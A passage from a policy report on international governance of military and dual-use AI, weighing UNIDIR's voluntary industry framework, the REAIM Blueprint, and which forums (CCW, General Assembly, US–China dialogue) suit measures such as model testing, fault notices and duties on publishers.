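UNIDIR's framework for industry is a voluntary starting point. UNIDIR launched it in A Coruña with the UN's human-rights office (UNIDIR, 2026), but still calls it "proposed" and invites contributions. Binding duties would have to come from the governments where publishers are based, above all the United States and China, or from general AI law such as the EU's. The Assembly's military AI resolutions are poorly suited to the question because they exclude civilian AI and many members would resist anything that looks like a limit on access. REAIM's 2024 Blueprint,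 *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, likewise asks that controls leave "equitable access" to AI's civilian benefits intact. Tests and fault notices would meet that condition, but requiring a licence to publish might not.

### Which measure to take where

| Measure | Forum to try first | Where else it could go | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of adapted models | CCW for weapons, a new UN working group for the rest | REAIM guidance | The procedure, but rarely the results |
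| Records of origin | The same two | UNIDIR's centre for a common form | Hashes, if the army shares them |
| Notice of dangerous incidents | US–China military lines | Regional agreements | Whether the other side answers |
| Notice of faults in shared models | General Assembly, through contact points | UNIDIR's centre | The fault itself, on the public weights |
| Reports of suspicious use | REAIM, through an independent register | ASEAN, for armed groups | The published evidence |
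| Criminal penalties for helping armed groups | Security Council | National law | Laws and prosecutions |
| Pledge on nuclear command | US–China dialogue | The five recognised nuclear powers | Almost nothing |
| Duties on publishers | National law and UNIDIR's framework | US–China dialogue, China's proposed organisation | Most of it |

Splitting the measures up has drawbacks. Small delegations already struggle to follow the CCW, the Assembly and REAIM, and a hostile government can answer a proposal in one forum by saying it belongs in another, as Russia does when it insists that autonomous weapons stay in the CCW. A single UN working group would reduce these drawbacks, which is the best argument for Vestner and Cleobury's consolidated forum.

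The forums can also reuse one another's work. Chile and South Korea evidently borrowed wording from REAIM's 2024 text for the views they sent to Guterres in 2025. Hiebert wants the middle powers that signed in A Coruña to write a code of conduct now and keep it until the great powers see its value. If that code included the duty to test and record adapted models, the CCW's drafters could borrow the relevant sentences in 2027, and the Assembly could recommend the rest to armies that never build autonomous weapons.
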